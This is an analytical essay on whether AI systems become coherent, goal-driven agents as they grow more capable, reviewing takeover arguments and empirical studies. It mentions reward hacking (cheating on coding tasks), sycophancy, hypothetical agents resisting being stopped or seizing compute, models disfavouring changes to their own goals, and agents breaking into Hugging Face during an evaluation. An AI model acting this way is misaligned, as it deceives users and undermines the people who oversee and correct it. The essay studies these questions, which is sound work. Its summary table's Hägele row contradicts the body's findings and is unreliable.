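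S.K. gives the most direct reply in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a set of comments on that essay. S.K. argues that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If both sides expect weak systems not to attempt a takeover, the lack of attempts isn't evidence for either. This is a good answer about takeovers, but the theory of ideal agents also has implications for smaller steps that weak systems can take. An agent that cares about finishing a task has a reason to get extra computing time, or to work around a person who wants to stop it halfway. A defender of the theory can say how much an agent must stand to gain before it does such things, and researchers can test that claim on present systems.

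They would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a success. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites cases such as a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and flattery are thoroughly human. S.K. replies that several models have shown a fascination with spirals that is hard to explain in human terms. Since nobody specified beforehand which behaviours would be alien, each side can cite the same evidence in its favour.

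Barnett and colleagues expect there to be time for better tests. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. If AI systems go through a similar stage, people will be able to observe how systems behave when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. S.K. replies with a fictional scenario in which a company trains a dangerous system step by step and misses a problem in an intermediate version because researchers can't read its reasoning. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but tests of intermediate systems are informative only if researchers can tell what those systems are doing.

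### Rival forecasts

The forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that the pessimists' theory is unfalsifiable, but allows that it might still be true. The post holds that current evidence favours alignment by default. It notes that pessimists can dismiss any good behaviour by arguing that a superintelligence will be very different from present models or that the models are hiding their aims. A full understanding of the models' internal workings might rule out hidden aims, but it would be very hard to achieve and wouldn't show what a different kind of system will do.

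The post adds that sceptics also disagree among themselves about why AI will be safe, and that each side thinks the other has the burden of proof. Sceptics can point out that people made earlier technologies safe by testing and improving them. Pessimists answer that nobody has ever built anything more capable than all of humanity. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people thought was likely before they looked at the arguments.

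The same applies to the limit reply. A critic who says that trained networks will remain bundles of habits, however capable they become, is also forecasting how systems nobody has seen will turn out. One participant in a related discussion argued that if two theories agree about everything observed so far, we can't use those observations to choose between them. We then have to compare their assumptions and simplicity.

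Another participant objected that the two sides aren't always equally easy to refute. An eruption tomorrow would refute the claim that a volcano will never erupt again, but no number of quiet years would refute the claim that it will. Similarly, if highly capable systems turn out to be coherent, the critic who said they never would be is wrong, while a defender who gives no date can always wait longer. The critic has therefore taken the greater risk of being proved wrong. That is a reason to ask the defender for more detail, but not to think the critic is right, since a prediction without a date can still come true.

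### Untestable, untested and indirectly tested

Whether the limit reply can be tested depends on the version, and some versions are untestable in principle. The claim that systems will be close to ideal at some level of capability cannot be tested if nobody ever specifies the level. The claim that capable systems will act as if they maximize some utility function cannot be tested because any behaviour maximizes one. The reply also becomes untestable if capability is defined as closeness to AIXI, because capable systems would then be close to ideal by definition.

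Other versions of the reply can't be tested yet but could be later. For example, a defender might claim that a system able to run a company for ten years without help will keep one goal throughout and resist attempts to change it. People could test this once such a system existed, but if the claim is right and the goal is bad, the test itself might cause a disaster. They would therefore have to decide what to do before seeing the result, so the lack of a test doesn't justify ignoring the claim, though it isn't evidence for the claim either.

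Researchers can test some versions of the reply on present systems, but only with added assumptions. If a model gives inconsistent answers about which of three cities it prefers, a defender may say that its answers don't reveal the preferences it acts on. If its answers are consistent, a critic may say that it has merely learned how sensible people talk. Added assumptions are normal in science. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling it, calculated that planet's position, and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they assumed that another unseen planet was responsible, but nobody found one, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both assumptions were reasonable because astronomers could check them separately. A defender who says that a model's answers don't show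 its real preferences should likewise name evidence that would show them, such as how the model spends a limited budget, and accept the result.

### Tests that researchers could run now

One test is to measure whether models become more consistent as they become more capable. The models would need to share a training method and differ only in size or amount of training, because extra training on forced comparisons could make a model's preferences more complete without making it more capable. The test should also include subjects that the training never covered, since both sides expect consistency on familiar ones.

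Inconsistent preferences don't always lead to losses, so exploitability needs its own test. Researchers could give an agent a budget and a set of goods, let an opponent offer it trades, and record how much it loses by its own stated values. An agent could have gaps in its preferences and still lose nothing if it follows Thornley's rule of never taking anything worse than an option it has turned down. A program that refuses every trade would also lose nothing, so the test should include trades that the agent ought to accept.

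Researchers could test whether goals persist by giving a system an aim in one task, such as keeping a bridge standing, and then an unrelated task where it could serve the same aim. The system should not carry over any memory or instructions, or the test would show only that it can use information from the first task. Researchers should also measure persistence within a single long task, where even the bridge planner needs a stable goal.

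A fourth test would show whether systems correct inconsistencies in their own choices. Researchers could let a system review a record of its choices, some of them inconsistent, and then write instructions or training examples for its successor. If the researchers never mention consistency, they can see whether the system looks for inconsistencies unprompted. If only some of the inconsistencies have led to worse results for the system, they can also see whether it fixes the harmless ones.

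These tests bear on the second premise, but they don't show how close to ideal a system must be before the theory's conclusions hold. The expectations below apply to defenders who think systems come to resemble one ideal agent with one goal. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim, that advanced systems will lack faults people can foresee, so he need only expect fewer foreseeable and damaging faults in the first two tests.

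| Test | What the limit reply should expect | What its critics should expect | What could mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of preferences as capability rises, with the training method held fixed | Inconsistent choices keep getting rarer, even on subjects outside training | They get rarer on familiar subjects and level off elsewhere | Weaker models may misunderstand the questions |
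| Exploitability | Losses keep shrinking, even when a skilled opponent devises unusual trades | Losses shrink for everyday trades but persist for unusual ones | The system may refuse all trades, or its stated values may not be the ones it acts on |
| Persistence of goals across contexts | More capable systems increasingly serve the same goal in unrelated tasks | Goals last longer within a task, but the next task starts afresh | Memory or shared instructions may carry the goal over |
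| Repair of the system's own inconsistencies | More capable systems look for faults unprompted and remove even those that have cost them nothing so far | Systems fix costly faults, or those that someone points out, and leave the rest | The system may be imitating what people write about consistency |

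## What measurements of trained models show about capability and coherence

Researchers have already run versions of the first of these tests. One group found that larger language models have more coherent preferences, another found no steady improvement with size, and a third found that larger models' mistakes are sometimes less consistent. These results seem to conflict, but the groups meant different things by "coherence", so more than one of them may be right.

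### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also asked each question with the options reversed, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

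They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so each outcome's utility is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, not a single number. Let $d$ be the amount by which the first outcome's mean exceeds the second's, and let $v$ be the sum of their two variances. The model should then choose the first outcome with probability

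$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fits circular preferences badly, because if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the mean for A would have to be higher than itself.

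The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also picked sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's preferences among them were circular. For the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a system that chooses at random.

An agent can rank every outcome without cycles and still not maximize expected utility. To do that, it must also value a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers tested this with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a model's other choices give $100 a utility of 2 and nothing a utility of 0, this lottery should have a utility of 1. The gap between the lotteries' measured utilities and these averages shrank as models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.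 The same happened when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

Some tests used open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, instead of a choice between two options. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and smaller models did so less often. Utilities that fit a model's forced choices are therefore only a rough guide to its other answers. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others, which it may deny if asked directly.

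This is the most direct evidence for the second premise of the limit reply, that more capable systems approach the ideal, because the researchers measured capability and coherence separately. But the models came from several developers and differed in more than size, and part of the trend may arise simply because larger models understand the descriptions better.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear formula could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, with more accurate predictions for larger models. This gives some support to the strongest version of the limit reply, that capable systems come to resemble the ideal agent internally. However, a model may contain information about how good an outcome is without using it to choose.

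Larger models also had more similar utilities. Expected-utility theory doesn't predict this, since it allows a coherent agent to want anything. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the similarity comes from overlapping training data, and the same data might explain some of the coherence. A model that has learned from human text how people usually rank events will give consistent answers about those events, whether or not capability produces coherence in general.

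The larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed, as the theory predicts for an agent that wants to keep its goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that present models resist attempts to change them.

In one respect, larger models were further from the ideal than smaller ones. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. An agent whose plans stay consistent over time discounts exponentially, meaning each extra month lowers a reward's value by the same percentage. Larger models fitted this pattern less well and came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the first months of delay lower the value by a larger percentage than later months do.

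Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward $n$ months away by $1 + n$. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because $1,500 divided by 2 is only $750. But it also prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, since those are worth about $107 and $77. If it applies the same rule each time, it will plan to wait for the larger sum but take the $1,000 when the year is up. Mazeika and colleagues measured only choices between money now and money later, so they didn't observe such reversals. They emphasize that a hyperbolic curve places considerable weight on the distant future. People discount in a similar way, so the models may have learned the pattern from human text.

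### Improving one option a little at a time

A forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap, because the model has to pick an option even if it has no preference. One way to detect the gap is to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices change.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made small improvements of this kind, though their aim was to test coherence in general. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each. They compared each of the seven versions, including the original, with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement. A series of seven comparisons, ordered from the worst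 version to the best, therefore passes only if the model never chooses a version less often than the one before it.

A model's preferences are circular if it chooses the fourth step of a ladder over a rival, the rival over the fifth step, and the fifth step over the fourth. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better version about 97 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding which version was better can't explain most of the failures.

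Across 16 configurations, meaning models with reasoning switched on or off, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the series passed. Six models appeared in both modes:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
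| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The score didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and two much smaller models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters scored about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

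The conclusion that reasoning matters more than size is well supported for the GPT-5.4 family but uncertain for other models. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the score by 17 to 33 points, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning added only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron, and it lowered GLM's score by almost 9 points.

These low scores are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that large models rarely have circular preferences. A series has six steps up and fails if there is a fall at any of them. If falls occurred independently at about 8 per cent of the steps, only about 60 per cent of the series would pass. Choosing a statement 10 times out of 20 at one step and 9 times at the next is enough to fail. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, and a statement's place on its ladder helped predict choices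 the researchers had held back. So a utility function can describe a model's choices well overall and still get fine distinctions wrong.

The test is also lenient because a series passes if the rate never changes, so a program that always chose the rival statement would score 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had notably flat results across the steps. Someone who would rather save a life than receive any pay rise, however large, would also produce flat results, so they aren't necessarily a fault. But they complicate the finding about reasoning, which raised the score in all three GPT-5.4 models while reducing the share of series with a clear upward trend (from 77 to 66 per cent for the full model). Some of the gain may therefore come from models responding less to the improvements.

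The failures may also reflect preferential gaps rather than circular preferences, since a model with no preference between two statements may pick either one, even after one of them improves slightly. On average, models without reasoning passed least often on personal freedom and religion, at about 40 per cent, and most often on life and species, at 68 per cent. Preferential gaps would explain this if outcomes involving freedom and religion are harder to compare. Ajayi and colleagues think the models reproduce contradictions in what people write about contested subjects. There is little evidence for either explanation, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

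Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too alike for a model to tell apart, and that six of their configurations come from one family of models. They also tested a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, which passed just 10 per cent of the time. This suggests that later training adds a lot of coherence. However, they scored this version by the probabilities it gave to each answer. Exact ties are less likely on that scale, so tiny falls may have counted against it more often.

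Developers may also be training models to be consistent. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* and conclude that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training. They cite methods that reward a model for behaving the same way when only an irrelevant part of a prompt changes. If coherence rises because developers reward it, capability alone may not produce it, and faults that nobody trains against may remain. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite evidence that models' personas drift during long conversations and tasks, so a model that answers separate questions consistently may not keep a stable goal over a ten-hour assignment.

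### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They reasoned that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal will tend to fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" will fail in a different way each time. To find out which kind of failure is more common, they generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

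$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and the error across all the tasks before dividing.

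This share can rise while the variance itself falls:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 80% |

The stronger model is less biased than the weaker one, and its answers vary less than half as much. Its error-incoherence is higher only because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

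In some cases, error-incoherence rises automatically as a model improves. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability $p$, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. One of the paper's measures of error is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. If the model commits fully to one answer each time, the score gives

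$$\text{error} = 2(1-p), \quad \text{bias}^2 = 2(1-p)^2, \quad \text{variance} = 2p(1-p)$$

On a single question, error-incoherence (the variance divided by the error) equals $p$, the probability that the model answers correctly. It is 0 for a model that is always wrong and 90 per cent for one that is right nine times out of ten. Over many questions, error-incoherence can still fall as models improve, if the remaining errors are mostly on questions that the model always gets wrong.

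Error-incoherence is different from breaking the axioms of expected utility. A model that makes the same circular choices every time breaks the axioms but has no variance. Another model may have perfectly coherent preferences and still vary its answers because it is unsure of the facts. The measure also requires a correct answer, which most preferences, such as a preference between two holidays, don't have.

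### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included programming and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

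The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer chain could justify any of them. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The researchers' comparison doesn't rule this out. A similar explanation could apply to programming, where a longer series of changes has more ways to go wrong.

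When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, however, accuracy on the science questions rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So reasoning doesn't seem to cause inconsistent errors in general. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The researchers think larger budgets may help because they give models more chances to notice errors and backtrack.

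Averaging several attempts had a much clearer effect. When the researchers combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If the weaker model in the table above averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.20 to 0.05, its error from 0.40 to 0.25, and its error-incoherence from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. This method works for exam questions, but an agent can't send four versions of an email and average the results.

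Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest group. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become more error-incoherent on the hardest questions.

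Error-incoherence rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate the program's steps, then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. The researchers interpret this as a sign that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it through a long series of steps.

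This interpretation is doubtful, because the networks always took the step with the highest predicted probability. The same network would follow the same path every time from the same starting point, so the variance came from differences between starting points. Suppose a network always stops a centimetre short of the bottom, whichever side it comes from. It makes the same mistake every time, but its final positions average out at the bottom, so it has no bias and its error-incoherence is 100 per cent.

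Hägele and colleagues also include a small survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. "Coherence" meant acting as if to optimize a single fixed utility function, which is close to its meaning in the limit reply. But the survey measures the opinions of 11 people, and an organization with many projects may look incoherent because its aims are complicated.

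### What inconsistent errors imply about goals

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents rather than the pursuit of a stable goal. If they are right, capable systems would be less like the ideal agent than the limit reply implies.

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the experiments don't support this prediction. He calls the results on size mixed at best, and points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. He also objects that error-incoherence can be high even when a model makes almost no errors, so a system that is very good at pursuing a harmful goal could still score as highly incoherent. He adds that the small networks' bias in the bowl task came from a lack of ability,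 so it isn't evidence about wrong goals.

A reply on behalf of the paper agreed with some of this, accepting that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. It suggested a narrower term, "cross-sample error-consistency", and noted that the study hadn't measured other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single attempt follow a pattern.

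Another comment pointed out that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an ideal player chooses at random so that opponents can't predict the next move. A measure that treats all variation as error would count this player as incoherent. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

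The best defence of the paper came from a commenter who accepted that "coherence" was a questionable name. Yudkowsky and others fear that AI systems will become very good at achieving things before they acquire the right goals. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would know how to pursue its wrong goal and would usually have no reason to do anything else. Finding that capable systems mostly fail inconsistently would therefore be evidence against the fear. The commenter considered the paper's evidence for this extremely weak but was glad that someone had found a way to study the question. RobertM replied that a system hiding its real aims could look inconsistent and friendly while people were testing it.

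The commenter's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't fit these tasks well. A model with a harmful long-term goal would usually gain nothing by repeatedly giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They believe the objectives in their tasks matched what people intended, and they worry that consistent errors will dominate as models become more capable if developers specify an objective badly. They also say they didn't investigate why error-incoherence increases.

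### Goals, games and predictions

A system can also fall short of the ideal by failing to use abilities it has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal they are given. They tested a model's abilities on small subtasks, calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. For example, a model might measure blocks accurately when that is its only task, but take too few measurements when it has to build the tallest tower it can.

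Tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic measured how fully each model used its abilities toward an assigned goal. Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed by this measure, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Goal-directedness also differed from performance, since a very capable model can do well while using only part of its ability. Because people assigned the goals, these tests don't show whether a model has goals of its own that last from one task to the next.

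Recent agents can pursue an assigned goal much further than their developers intend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This looks like pursuing a goal within a task, but one incident isn't enough to establish how coherence changes with capability.

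Go provides a longer record of what happens to faults as systems improve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though it was bad at ordinary Go. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it before KataGo responded to the danger. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

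In a sequel, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including training the programs against such attacks. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

These results count against Yudkowsky's claim that powerful agents will lack faults that people can foresee, at least if "powerful" includes superhuman skill at one game. Training had put KataGo under intense pressure to win, but mostly against opponents that didn't use the trick, so the fault rarely made it lose. A defender of the claim can answer that KataGo couldn't study its own defeats or redesign itself, as a more general agent might. That is a fair answer, but it relies on self-improvement, rather than training pressure, to remove such faults.

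Training has come much closer to the ideal on narrow prediction tasks. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents*, studied networks that practise on many versions of a task and have to adapt to each new version. Suppose each version is a coin with a different bias, and every bias is equally likely. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best possible estimate of the chance of another head is

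$$\frac{7+1}{10+2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Training a network to predict well pushes it towards this formula's answers, even though no one gives it the formula. Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian agent on several prediction tasks and simple gambling tasks. The networks' internal computations were also similar to the ideal agent's, in that each could approximately simulate the other.

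This result is good evidence that training can approach an ideal when the ideal is well defined and the network is trained on the same kinds of problem it is tested on. The range of training problems supplied the prior, so there was no need to choose a reference machine. The result concerns predictions and choices for rewards that the researchers set, and doesn't show that networks develop coherent preferences of their own.

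| Study | What "coherence" meant, or the nearest thing measured | Direction of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices that fit a single utility function, with few circles and consistent values for lotteries | Rises with size and exam scores, but larger models discount the future less consistently |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Never choosing an option less often after it improves | No steady trend with size; reasoning raised the score in five of six models |
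| Hägele and colleagues | A low share of error from inconsistency between attempts | Falls with longer reasoning; with size, mostly rises on easy questions and stays level or falls on the hardest |
| Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues | Full use of a model's abilities for an assigned goal | Incomplete in most models, and distinct from performance |
| Wang, Gleave and colleagues; Tseng, McLean and colleagues | Having no weakness that an opponent can reliably exploit | Superhuman skill and three defences didn't remove the weakness |
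| Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues | Predictions and choices that match an ideal Bayesian agent's | Training brings networks very close on narrow tasks |
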